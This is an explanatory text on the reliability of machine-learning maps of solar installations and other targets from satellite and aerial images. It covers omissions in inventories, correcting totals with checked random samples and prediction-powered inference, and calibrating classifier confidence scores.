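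Fujita and colleagues' comparison gives a better idea of omissions. Of the 1,082 sites that volunteers had mapped on OpenStreetMap, 101 were outside the database's scope, 928 matched an entry and 53 were missing, so the database lacked about 5% of the eligible sites. The real share may be higher, because the team accepted matches up to three kilometres away and could have matched a missing site to a neighbour's entry. Volunteers may also tend to map conspicuous sites, which are the least likely to be missing from an official list.

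Almost all of these checks compare images with other images or records, but Feng, Niu and colleagues (2024) also collected samples through field surveys for *A 10-m national-scale map of ground-mounted photovoltaic power stations in China*.

### What reviewing every detection achieves

Kruitwagen and colleagues reviewed every detection in the 2021 inventory and also measured recall in regions where they had labelled every site they could see. This allows a direct test of whether an inventory is reliable once people have looked at every entry.

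| Site area (square metres) | Precision before review | Precision after review | Recall of final inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 to 1,000 | 28% | 96.6% | 4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 42% | 96.0% | 43% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 69% | 98.9% | 88% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 85% | 98.1% | 97% |
| Over 1 million | 93% | 97.2% | 94% |

Two people reviewed the detections in about a week, at roughly 3,000 an hour, and raised precision to at least 96% in every size class. But they saw only what the models had flagged, so they couldn't recover sites the models had missed. If a region had 1,000 sites in the smallest class, the models would find about 40 of them, along with roughly 100 false alarms. The review would remove nearly all the false alarms, but about 960 real sites would still be missing from the inventory.

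Reviewers can add omissions by rejecting real sites that are hard to see. Automatic filters can also remove real sites. Robinson and colleagues' filter raised precision for solar objects from 24% to 51% but lowered recall from 21.6% to 19.6%.

Lowering the confidence threshold and having people review many more candidates helps only if the model detects the missing sites at the lower threshold. At an early stage of the Sentinel-2 search, about 99% of the detections in the smallest class were false, yet the model had found only 5% of the real sites, so more reviewing could not have recovered the rest.

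An estimate of total non-residential capacity can still be usable if the inventory misses most small sites, since sites over 10,000 square metres hold 97% of that capacity, according to Kruitwagen and colleagues. But a count of sites would be too low, and the inventory can't be used to conclude that a village has no solar panels. The omissions could also affect the team's finding that solar sites most often replace cropland, if small sites stand on different kinds of land than large ones.

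The recall figures are limited because the team chose test regions in countries with a lot of solar power and searched only land within about seven kilometres of inhabited areas. Recall was also slightly lower in countries absent from the data used to tune the system, a mild case of distribution shift.

### Greenhouses, small roofs and unfinished sites

Greenhouses were a common false alarm in both image sources that Kruitwagen and colleagues used. In the sharper SPOT images, their model also mistook row crops, evenly spaced trees, water and mountain shadows for solar panels. In Sentinel-2 images, it flagged chicken sheds, deserts, sports fields and tennis courts. TransitionZero reports car parks as another false alarm. A person looking at a sharp image can usually reject these errors.

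Look-alikes on roofs are harder to tell from panels. A skylight is also a dark rectangle, and metal roofing can reflect light much as panels do. Kasmi and colleagues found that false detections were on average somewhat larger than real ones, which they think may be due to metal roofs. In their comparison, 76.6% of detections were correct by number but only 73.3% by capacity, so a precision based on counts would underestimate the share of capacity that comes from false detections.

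Solar water heaters look enough like electric panels that people can also confuse the two. When the team relabelled 500 detections without seeing the original labels, the two rounds agreed on 94%, but that figure would include any water heater mislabelled as a panel both times. The detector ignores anything smaller than about 11 square metres, which excludes the most common small water heaters but also small plug-in solar kits.

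Rooftop systems differ from solar farms mainly in size, so a national rooftop inventory needs much sharper images than a global inventory of solar farms. In the French departments (administrative areas) where the detections and the grid records agreed, the median rooftop system had a capacity of about three kilowatts. At the team's conversion rate of 5.5 square metres per kilowatt, a system of that size covers about 17 square metres. That is a sixth of one Sentinel-2 pixel, but over 400 pixels in the French aerial photographs, which have a resolution of 20 centimetres.

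Sources may disagree about a site under construction without either being wrong. Kruitwagen and colleagues show a new array in the United States that appears in Sentinel-2 images but not in the SPOT image of the same place. Where it can, TransitionZero gives the dates of the last image without the finished plant and the first image with it. Fujita and colleagues could not see 183 of the plants on the federal list, which they attributed to delays in the images. Nearly all of those 183 had started operating since 2018. A reviewer looking at an old photograph may likewise reject a real site. Kasmi checked OpenPVMapper's entries against a different set of images, partly because those images can be more recent.

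### Rooftop inventories in France

OpenPVMapper lists 1,135,850 installations. Kasmi built it from three sources: DeepPVMapper, a detector that runs on aerial photographs; FRPV, a dataset that gives each building a probability of having panels; and OpenStreetMap. Kasmi removed 8,659 duplicate pairs when merging them. Some systems may still be listed twice, because one that covers two sides of a roof can appear as two outlines.

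Kasmi's review of 1,862 entries suggests that about 74% of the database is correct. Entries with only one source were correct 71.5% of the time, and those with two sources 96.9%. The number of sources is therefore a useful quality label, but only 38% of entries have at least two. By my calculation from the reported precisions, dropping the rest would remove about half of the real installations along with nearly all the false ones.

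Only about 45% of the entries that came from DeepPVMapper alone were correct. This figure understates the detector's overall precision because it leaves out detections that another source confirmed. Including them raises it to about 72%. Kasmi and colleagues measured 82% for the same detector in their audit of the French grid records. Part of the gap may come from OpenPVMapper's policy of keeping a detection from an old photograph even if newer ones show no panels there, which lets false detections accumulate.

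Kasmi checked completeness only by comparing total capacity with the records of Enedis, France's main distribution company. For systems below 36 kilowatts, the database listed 109% of the capacity Enedis had recorded at the end of 2024, 98% in mid-2025 and 92% at the end of 2025. The percentage fell because Enedis's records grew while the database stayed the same. Even the 98% is weak evidence of completeness, because false entries offset missing ones. If a quarter of the listed capacity is false, as the precision suggests, real panels account for only about 73% of Enedis's mid-2025 figure.

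To measure omissions directly, Kasmi and colleagues assembled 13,847 installations from OpenStreetMap and their own reading of the photographs, without using the detector, and found 61% of them among the detections. The detector's recall was much higher in earlier benchmark tests (the paper gives both 0.84 and 0.96), but those tests covered the model alone, and later processing removes some correct detections. The 61% could still be too high for rooftops as a whole, because the team counted only systems that a person could see in the photographs. Panels under trees or in deep shade are missing from both the test and the inventory.

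Performance also varied within France. In a relabelled sample of 40 detections in Paris, only 11 were correct (28%, with an interval of 16 to 43%). Under the original labels, only seven of the same 40 were correct, so people also had trouble with the Paris images.

The year of the photographs made no clear difference to recall after the team allowed for differences between departments. This is reassuring for comparisons between areas photographed in different years. But all the photographs came from the national mapping agency, which kept their colour and brightness stable, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work on another provider's images. Kasmi refers readers to a 2025 paper with colleagues, *Space-scale exploration of the poor reliability of deep learning models*, for the detector's known biases.

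### Comparing an inventory with an official register

An official register doesn't depend on images, so it could be used to find solar panels that an inventory missed, but it may itself be unreliable. TransitionZero quotes Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, as saying, "The official data is rubbish."

Inventories sometimes give the wrong location for a solar farm. Fujita and colleagues moved 2,653 of the coordinates on the federal list. The median move was 100 metres, but a tenth were at least 1.1 kilometres. Some of the original points lay in towns with no panels nearby, and the team believes they were the owners' office addresses. Automatically matching detections to these points would have counted real solar farms as false inclusions and the offices as omissions. *An Artificial Intelligence Dataset for Solar Energy Locations in India* also describes 191 points from OpenStreetMap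 and conservation partners that did not accurately match the sites.

Dates matter even more where solar power is growing quickly. The French transmission operator's register listed 4.89 gigawatts of small systems, but only 3.90 gigawatts had been connected by the time each municipality was photographed from the air. Kasmi and colleagues' corrected estimate was 4.03 gigawatts. They compared it with the register as it stood on the exact day of each photograph; against the full register, the estimate would have looked 18% too low. When they moved the cut-off date by three months either way, the national estimate ranged from 8.5% above the register to 3.1% below it.

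The comparison also depends on the conversion from roof area to capacity. The team used 5.5 square metres per kilowatt but considered anything from 5.0 to 6.0 plausible. The estimate would be about 14% above the register at 5.0 and about 5% below it at 6.0, so the close national agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team checked the conversion against the sizes of systems in the register, using only departments where the two totals already agreed. This check makes 5.5 more credible, although the choice of departments depended on that figure.

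Privacy rules can make a solar register look less complete than it is. France's public register withholds figures for the 14,019 municipalities with fewer than ten installations. When Kasmi and colleagues added up the published municipal figures, 32 of 93 departments seemed to have too little registered capacity. When the withheld capacity was included, only eight did.

The transmission operator's register listed less capacity than the corrected estimates allowed in 25 departments, and 18 of them still fell short when the team allowed for detection errors that vary with system size. One cause seems to be how records reach the operator. About 130 companies distribute electricity in France, most of them small and local. The ratio of registered to detected capacity was 42% lower in municipalities with a local distributor than in other municipalities of the same department. The detector found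 similar amounts of solar power in both groups, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. Outsiders can't repeat the full municipal analysis because the register is confidential, but the team released enough data to confirm the direction of the effect.

A detected system that is missing from the register may be off-grid, exempt from the usual declaration or no longer in use. Someone would have to contact the owner or the distributor to find out. In Pakistan, the gap between the register and independent estimates is too large for such cases to matter much. The register, which covers systems that sell power back to the grid, lists about 5 to 6 gigawatts, while estimates from satellite maps and household surveys put distributed solar capacity at 27.5 to 33.5 gigawatts.

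## Correcting totals with a checked sample

Kasmi and colleagues corrected their total of French solar detections for known error rates before comparing it with the grid register. The same method works for ponds, seagrass or any other target, even if the model isn't good. It requires experts to check a random sample of tiles, including some in which the model found nothing.

### Why counting labels gives a biased total

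A count of flagged tiles includes the false positives and leaves out the false negatives, so it is wrong by the difference between the two. Running the model on more tiles doesn't help, because a count that is 20% too high in one province will also be 20% too high for a whole country with the same landscape.

The bias in totals taken from maps can be large. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bastin and colleagues in which people labeled high-resolution images of the world's drylands. The resulting estimate of forest area was 40 to 47% higher than earlier estimates from satellite maps.

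Multiplying the count by the model's precision and dividing by its recall would give the correct total if both were known exactly. But both can change from one region to another, as recall did when the pond classifiers were used in Amazonas, so they have to be measured in the area being counted. Recall is harder to measure because the missed targets could be in any of the unflagged tiles.

### Probability samples

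In a probability sample, a random procedure selects the units, and every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) calls using a probability sample its most critical recommendation on sampling. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, also requires one.

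Tiles can have different chances of being selected for checking, but each chance must be known in order to work out how many tiles a checked tile represents. A checked tile that had a 1 in 25 chance of selection represents 25 tiles, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance represents 100. This rules out samples of tiles chosen because they were near a road or looked odd, since their chances of selection are unknown.

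A random sample can still leave out part of the area. TransitionZero's random check of its solar inventory, for instance, could not correct the total because solar farms missing from the inventory had no chance of being selected.

### A corrected total, step by step

Suppose a model labels 100,000 tiles and flags 5,000 as containing solar panels. Experts check 200 flagged tiles and 800 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group, or stratum.

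| | Tiles | Checked | With panels | Estimated total | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 4,250 | 126.6 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 800 | 8 (1%) | 950 | 334.4 |
| Both | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 5,200 | 357.5 |

The corrected total is 5,000 × 0.85 + 95,000 × 0.01 = 5,200 tiles. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary between samples, is calculated for each stratum as

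N × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

where N is the number of tiles in the stratum, n the number checked and p the share with panels. The two standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 357.5. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 4,500 to 5,900.

The model's count of 5,000 was only 4% too low because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. By these estimates, about 750 of the flagged tiles had no panels, and the model missed about 950 tiles that did. Recall is 4,250 / 5,200, or about 82%, with an interval of roughly 71 to 92%.

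Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged tiles, which account for 87% of the squared standard error. Each of the eight panels found there represents about 119 tiles, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by about that many. With so few panels found, the simple formula also puts the interval for missed tiles a little too low, at 290 to 1,610, compared with about 480 to 1,860 for the Wilson interval.

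If the experts had found no panels in the 800 tiles, the simple formula would give that stratum a standard error of zero, even though up to about 0.4% of the unflagged tiles, or 360, could still contain panels. Similarly, Quaade and colleagues found no missed fish cages in their random sample but still allowed for some.

The calculation does not assume that the model is good. If the model had flagged 5,000 tiles at random, both strata would contain panels at the same rate, and the corrected total would still be right on average, but the margin would grow from about 700 tiles to about 1,470. Without any model, a simple random sample of 1,000 tiles would give a margin of about 1,380. The model in the example therefore cuts the margin by about half, and a simple random sample would need about 3,900 checks to achieve the same margin.

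In simulations reported in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value 93.8 to 96.5% of the time across all conditions tested, including those where the model made systematic errors.

### Where to spend the checks

An analyst who can afford 1,000 checks could divide them differently. The table assumes that the shares with panels stay at 85% and 1%.

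| Flagged / unflagged tiles checked | Standard error, flagged | Standard error, unflagged | Margin on the total | Margin on precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 950 | 255 | 307 | ±782 | ±10.0 points |
| 200 / 800 | 127 | 334 | ±701 | ±5.0 points |
| 500 / 500 | 80 | 423 | ±844 | ±3.1 points |
| 800 / 200 | 63 | 670 | ±1,319 | ±2.5 points |

Dividing the checks between strata in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)) gives the smallest margin of error for the total. Here, that means checking about 160 flagged and 840 unflagged tiles. The margin is then ±697, barely smaller than with 200 and 800.

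Checking mostly flagged tiles leaves the total uncertain, even though those tiles are more interesting to look at and give a precise estimate of the model's precision. With 800 flagged and 200 unflagged checks, the total would be almost as uncertain as it would be without a model. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) describes the same conflict between estimating precision and estimating totals for maps of land-cover change.

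### The stratified estimator and the rules for map area

The calculation above is the simplest case of the stratified estimator that Olofsson and colleagues recommend for maps with any number of classes:

estimated share of class k = Σᵢ Wᵢ × nᵢₖ / nᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the share of the map labelled as class i, nᵢ is the number of checked units with that label, and nᵢₖ is how many of those the experts assign to class k. Multiplying the result by the total area gives the corrected area of class k.

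Their made-up example is a map of 10 million satellite pixels, 200,000 of them labelled as deforestation. Analysts check 640 pixels. They confirm deforestation in 66 of the 75 checked pixels with that label. They also find it in one of 165 pixels labelled as stable forest, two of 325 labelled as stable non-forest and none of 75 labelled as forest gain. The corrected area is

200,000 × 66/75 + 3,200,000 × 1/165 + 6,450,000 × 2/325 = 235,086 pixels

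with a margin of 68,418 either way. The three missed pixels supply a quarter of the estimate and about 95% of its squared standard error. The interval, about 167,000 to 304,000, also includes the map's original 200,000, so the sample doesn't show that the map's total was wrong. It does show how wrong it could be, which the map alone could not.

Olofsson and colleagues recommend several other practices:

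- Correct obvious errors in the map before drawing the sample.
- Keep the checked sample separate from the training data.
- Use better images for the reference labels than for the map, or a more careful reading of the same ones.
- Check 50 to 100 units in each rare class, and divide the rest roughly in proportion to area.
- Report both the mapped area and the corrected area, with a confidence interval for the latter.
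- Record every departure from random sampling.

They also advise against kappa for judging maps, because its correction for chance agreement doesn't describe the accuracy a map user will meet.

*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports tree crop areas corrected with a checked sample, but only for countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land. The correction changes the totals without relabelling any pixels, so adding up the pixels of the published map still gives the uncorrected total.

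### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the model's average instead of working stratum by stratum. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. For an average, the estimate is

average model label over all tiles + average of (expert label − model label) over the checked tiles

Suppose experts check a simple random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 tiles. The model flagged 50 of these, eight wrongly, and missed ten that have panels. Its average label over all 100,000 tiles is 0.05. The average error on the checked tiles is (10 − 8) / 1,000, or 0.002. Adding this to 0.05 gives a corrected average of 0.052, or 5,200 tiles, with a margin of about 830. The expert labels alone give the same total, but with a margin of about 1,380.

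The stratified sample had a smaller margin, about 700, because it checked more of the flagged tiles. For a yes-or-no total, prediction-powered inference has no advantage over a well-designed stratified sample. As Song and colleagues explain, its original version is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for other quantities, such as regression coefficients, and for predictions that are amounts instead of classes.

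It doesn't always beat the expert labels alone, either. When experts have checked only a small share of the tiles, it gives a narrower interval if

variance of model labels < 2 × covariance of model and expert labels

The covariance measures how closely the two sets of labels vary together. When the labels are yes-or-no and the target is rare, the uncertainty of the expert-only estimate depends on the number of tiles with panels (true positives plus false negatives), while the uncertainty of the corrected estimate depends on the number of errors (false positives plus false negatives). False negatives count toward both, so the correction helps if true positives outnumber false positives, which means precision is above about 50%. In Paris, where most of the sampled solar detections were wrong, the corrected estimate would probably be worse than the expert-only estimate.

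A later version called PPI++ protects against this by multiplying the model's labels by a number λ between 0 and 1, both in the overall average and in the correction. With λ = 0 the model has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The software chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In the example, this λ is about 0.83, which reduces the margin from 830 to 800.

PPI++ can be worse than the expert labels alone when the sample is small, but never when it is large. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on the expert labels alone only if the correlation between model and expert values exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. With 27 labels, the correlation must be above 0.2.

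The model must not have trained on the images that the experts check. If it has, it will make fewer mistakes on them than on other images, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues tested this with US housing prices predicted from satellite images and found that reusing the training data made the intervals too narrow.

Setting labels aside for the correction leaves fewer for training the model, which is a problem when labels are scarce. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use every label for both. It divides the labels into ten parts and calculates the correction for each part using a model trained on the other nine. In a test on deforestation, this gave narrower intervals than either the expert labels alone or the original method, which had to reserve a tenth of the labels for training.

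Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates the Amazon's deforestation rate with a method that adds decision trees to the correction. With 800 expert labels, the method's confidence interval was 9% narrower than that of PPI++, which would need about 170 more labels to match it.

### When label errors distort a relationship

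Researchers often want to know how two things are related, for instance whether fish ponds are more common where rivers are murky. Correcting the total number of ponds is not enough to answer this.

Suppose ponds appear in 10% of tiles in both clear-water and murky-water districts, so pond frequency is unrelated to murkiness. The model has learned to treat brown water as a sign of a pond. In murky districts it finds 90% of ponds and wrongly flags 3% of tiles without ponds, while in clear districts it finds 60% and wrongly flags 1%.

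| | True share with ponds | Share flagged | Flagged share after correcting the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear-water districts | 10% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Murky-water districts | 10% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The map shows ponds as 70% more common in murky districts. If both groups of districts are the same size, the average flagged share is 9.3%. Scaling all the districts' shares up by the same factor, so that the average is the correct 10%, leaves this false 70% difference unchanged. More tiles would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

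Errors unrelated to the explanatory variable do less harm, but how much depends on which variable contains them. According to Lu and colleagues, random noise in the outcome leaves the slope of a linear regression unbiased, while random noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls that variable's slope toward zero. Yes-or-no labels are different because a missed pond can only lower the count and a false alarm can only raise it. If recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 2% everywhere, the map shows only 88% of any real difference between districts.

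Prediction-powered inference can correct the slope directly. The analyst fits the same regression three times, once to the model's labels for the whole map, once to the model's labels for the checked tiles and once to the experts' labels for those tiles. Then

corrected slope = slope from the whole map + (expert slope − model slope on the checked tiles)

In the pond example, the whole map shows a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Suppose the model's labels on the checked tiles show a difference of 5.1 points and the experts' labels show 0.6. The corrected difference is 4.8 + (0.6 − 5.1) = 0.3 points, close to the true value of zero.

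Lu and colleagues tried this on four regressions, with 500 to 1,386 reference labels in each. They knew the true slopes in two, because they had reference values for every location. Estimates from the maps alone had errors ranging from −18.9% to +64.3%, and all but one of their confidence intervals missed the true value. The corrected intervals all contained the true values.

The corrected intervals were also narrower than those from the reference labels alone, but by very different amounts. The largest gain was equivalent to having 16.7 times as many reference labels, which makes an interval about a quarter as wide. The smallest gain, for the link between deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon and distance from rivers, was equivalent to having 1.2 times as many, which makes an interval 9% narrower. In that case the correction changed the conclusion, because the map alone showed clearly more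 deforestation near rivers, while the corrected interval included zero.

A map can have a high accuracy score and still produce a badly wrong slope. In one simulation, Lu and colleagues distorted a population map so that it understated dense populations. The map still captured 92% of the variation in population, but using it uncorrected nearly doubled the estimated slope between population and forest cover.

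Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, studies checked samples in which each location's chance of selection is unknown. Adjusting such a sample to match the whole map on average can still give the wrong slope. The confidence interval may not reveal this error because it reflects variation between samples, not the remaining bias. If the chances of selection are known, weighting each check accordingly gives an unbiased estimate even when nearby locations have similar errors, so the dispute over spatial cross-validation doesn't arise in that case.

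### Rare targets

Checked samples take a lot of expert work when targets are rare. To estimate the number of missed tiles to within about half of its value, experts have to find around 15 of them. That takes about 1,500 checks if 1% of unflagged tiles contain panels, and about 15,000 if 0.1% do.

Better strata can reduce the margin of error without more checks. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* recommends buffers, which are usually bands around mapped sites where missed targets are more likely. A model's confidence scores can also be used to define strata where misses are more likely. Suppose that 10,000 of the 95,000 unflagged tiles have middling scores and contain 760 of the 950 missed panels. If experts check 200 flagged tiles, 300 unflagged tiles with middling scores and 500 of the remaining tiles, the margin of error on the total falls from 700 to about 525 with the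 same 1,000 checks. Inaccurate scores would widen the interval but not bias the total.

Strata don't help much if nothing visible indicates which targets the model will miss, as with panels hidden under trees. A programme that can't check enough images to narrow the interval should then report the wide one. The uncorrected count would look more precise only because it leaves out the uncertainty about missed targets.

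### Places that experts can't check

A random sample may include sites that can't be checked because they are dangerous to visit, the landowner refuses access or cloud always hides them. The estimate then no longer covers the whole area. Replacing these sites with nearby ones that are easier to reach makes the estimate worse if, for instance, ponds are more common along roads.

Olofsson and colleagues advise reporting how much of the sample was inaccessible. An analyst can also calculate how much the inaccessible part could change the total. If 9,500 of the unflagged tiles in the solar example were inaccessible, and between 0 and 5% of them had panels, they would add between 0 and 475 tiles to the total. At the usual rate of 1%, they would add 95.

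If some places are harder to reach, experts can plan fewer visits there and give each visit more weight. They can't do this when the chance of a check depends on what the check would find, for example if owners of unlicensed ponds turn inspectors away. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was biased in that situation, including using the expert labels alone.

Panels and most ponds are visible in high-resolution images, so checking them rarely requires a visit, but checking seagrass in deep or murky water often does. A survey could have divers check a smaller random subsample and use their findings to correct the readings from images.

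### Errors in the checks

Any mistakes the experts make also affect the corrected total. If they wrongly saw panels in 0.5% of the empty unflagged tiles, the total would be about 470 tiles too high, a 9% overestimate that the interval wouldn't reflect.

A second expert can recheck the few unflagged tiles where the first expert reported a panel, which takes minutes. This removes only false finds, so someone also has to recheck a random share of the tiles the first expert called empty. Otherwise, missed panels will make the total too low.

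### Totals and single labels

Correcting the total doesn't make any single label more reliable. In the solar example, a flagged tile has an 85% chance of containing panels before and after the correction, and nobody knows which of the unchecked flagged tiles are false alarms.

Satellite maps of household wealth show how much the two kinds of reliability can differ. In *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), a model's predictions captured about 75% of the variation in wealth between surveyed neighbourhoods, but the typical 90% interval for one neighbourhood was 28.7 points wide on the wealth index. Centred on the average, an interval that wide would range from households with basic floors and few durable possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

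## What a confidence score means

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often labels are correct, so that labels scored 0.95 are wrong 5% of the time and labels scored 0.6 are wrong 40% of the time. Calibrated scores could help a user decide, tile by tile, which flagged solar tiles to accept and which to treat as likely false alarms, but training doesn't guarantee that scores are calibrated.

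### How a classifier produces a score

A neural network first gives each possible label a raw number called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of label j = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of label j, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 3 for roe deer, 1 for red deer and 0 for wild boar. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

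These scores look like probabilities because softmax makes any three numbers add up to 1. If the animal is a fallow deer and the network has no label for that species, the scores still add up to 1, and roe deer may still get 0.84.

Training pushes the scores towards true probabilities at first, but can later make them too high. The usual training loss is −log(score of the right label). Over an endless supply of new images, true probabilities would give the lowest average loss. In practice, the network trains on the same images many times. Once it labels nearly all of them correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by making the logits larger. Doubling the logits in the example raises the top score from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the label. New images then get very high scores too, although the network mislabels them more often than the training images.

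*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) shows how high scores can be on familiar data. Its UK mammal detector processed all 48,165 labelled instances in the project's dataset, with a mean score of at least 0.95 for every class and only 13 detections below 0.4. The paper warns that these scores don't measure correctness.

### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers sort labels into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its labels that are right. If 200 labels score about 0.9 and 150 of them (75%) are right, the model is overconfident by about 15 percentage points in that bin. The Wilson interval for the share is about 69 to 80%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

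A reliability diagram plots the share of right labels against the average score, bin by bin. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (labels in bin / all labels) × |share right − average score|

| Average score | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap |
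| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For these 400 labels, ECE is (200 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.05) / 400, or about 0.09.

A model can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help find errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and scores every label 0.9, its ECE is zero, but the scores can't be used to choose which labels to check. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones when it is calculated on those two groups, rather than on images with and without eelgrass. ECE can also hide problems with individual species, because overconfidence about lynx and underconfidence about foxes can cancel within a bin.

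### Temperature scaling and bursts of photographs

Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test on wildlife cameras, reported in *Beyond accuracy*, the preprint of *Being confident in confidence scores* (2024). They trained five types of neural network on 368,786 cropped animal pictures, mainly from France, to choose among 22 classes. They then tested the networks on about 208,000 images from separate studies in the Pyrenees, the French Alps and Portugal.

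The more accurate networks were generally better calibrated. On the Portuguese images, the best network, ConvNext, had an ECE of 0.024 and the second best had 0.050. MobileNet, a small network that could run inside a camera, had 0.343.

The team then tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the roe deer's score falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Most of the networks needed a T above 1, which means they had been overconfident.

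Using a single T per network for all three places reduced ECE by 38% on average. Dussert and colleagues chose T using the test images themselves, so the gain would probably be smaller on new images. But for the more accurate networks, the best T was similar in all three places, which suggests it can transfer. Even a 38% reduction would leave MobileNet's ECE far above ConvNext's.

Temperature scaling assumes that a model's confidence is too high or too low to the same degree on new images as on those used to choose T. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a case where this assumption failed. A small multimodal model identified food in clear photographs with 99% accuracy but gave a confidence of only about 0.9, so the best T for those photographs raised its scores. On very dark versions of the photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, and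 the same T increased ECE from 0.65 to 0.76.

Wildlife cameras often take several photographs in a burst, and combining them also helps. Suppose there are two possible species, and the logits are 4 and 0 for a clear photograph and 0 and 0 for a blurred one. The first species scores 0.98 in the clear photograph and 0.50 in the blurred one. Averaging these scores gives 0.74, while averaging the logits before applying softmax gives 0.88.

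In tests by Dussert and colleagues, averaging either scores or logits across a burst made labels more accurate, but averaging scores left the models underconfident. Averaging logits gave the best calibration, with an ECE of about 0.012 on average. Both methods assume that the whole burst shows the same species and that the model doesn't make the same mistake on every photograph. If unfamiliar vegetation causes the model to mistake a roe deer for a red deer in every photograph, averaging ten of them won't correct the label.

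### Fitting the scores to local images

A user can also check some local images and fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

where s is the raw score, and a and b are the values that best fit the checked labels. In a study of multimodal models on medical images, Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that simple corrections of this kind consistently worked better than changing how the prompt asked for a confidence value.

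The checked images must be representative of the images the curve will be used on, and include enough errors to show the curve's shape. A change in prevalence alone can make the curve badly wrong. Suppose a tile scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of containing a pond in a region where 20% of tiles have ponds. In a region where only 2% do, the same score would mean a chance of about 42%, even if ponds and other land look the same in both regions. The odds of a pond before looking at the image are about 12 times lower there, which reduces the odds after looking from 9 to 0.73.

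Conformal prediction takes a different approach and returns a set of labels instead of a probability. Singh, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Probabilistic Machine Learning in Earth Observation Using Conformal Prediction*, bring it to satellite monitoring. A simple version with a 10% error rate works like this:

1. Check 99 images that the model did not train on, and note the score it gave the right label in each.
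2. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, return every label that scores at least as high as the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.15, a photograph with scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets one label, roe deer. A blurrier photograph with scores of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 gets two, roe deer and red deer. On average, at least 90% of these sets of labels contain the right one. This guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

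Conformal prediction assumes that the checked and new images are exchangeable, as they would be if someone had drawn both at random from the same collection. If the checked images come from summer and the new ones from winter, the error rate could be much higher than 10%. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 95% of them show deer and 5% show lynx, the prediction sets could include the right label for 92% of the deer but only 52% of the lynx and still meet the 90% target. Someone studying lynx would need a separate cut-off based on checked lynx images.

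### Accepting every label above a threshold

A user who accepts every label above a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest can measure the error rate among the accepted labels directly, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. But correct labels must score higher than incorrect ones, both in general and at the site being studied, and the discarded images must resemble the ones that are kept.

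Scores don't always separate right labels from wrong ones. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs. All its answers scored at least 0.9, but only 55.6% were right, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every mistake. Short answers may partly explain the extreme scores, according to the paper.

Scores that work well in one setting may fail in another. Ferdous also scored answers by the average probability that the model assigned to the words it produced. With heavy glare, this score had an AUROC of 0.91 for separating right answers from wrong ones. In the darkest photographs, the AUROC was 0.62, and its interval included 0.5, the value for random guessing. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) lists distribution shift and rare species among the obstacles to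 calibrating models for sound recordings too. A user can test a threshold by checking a random sample of local images that score above and below it.

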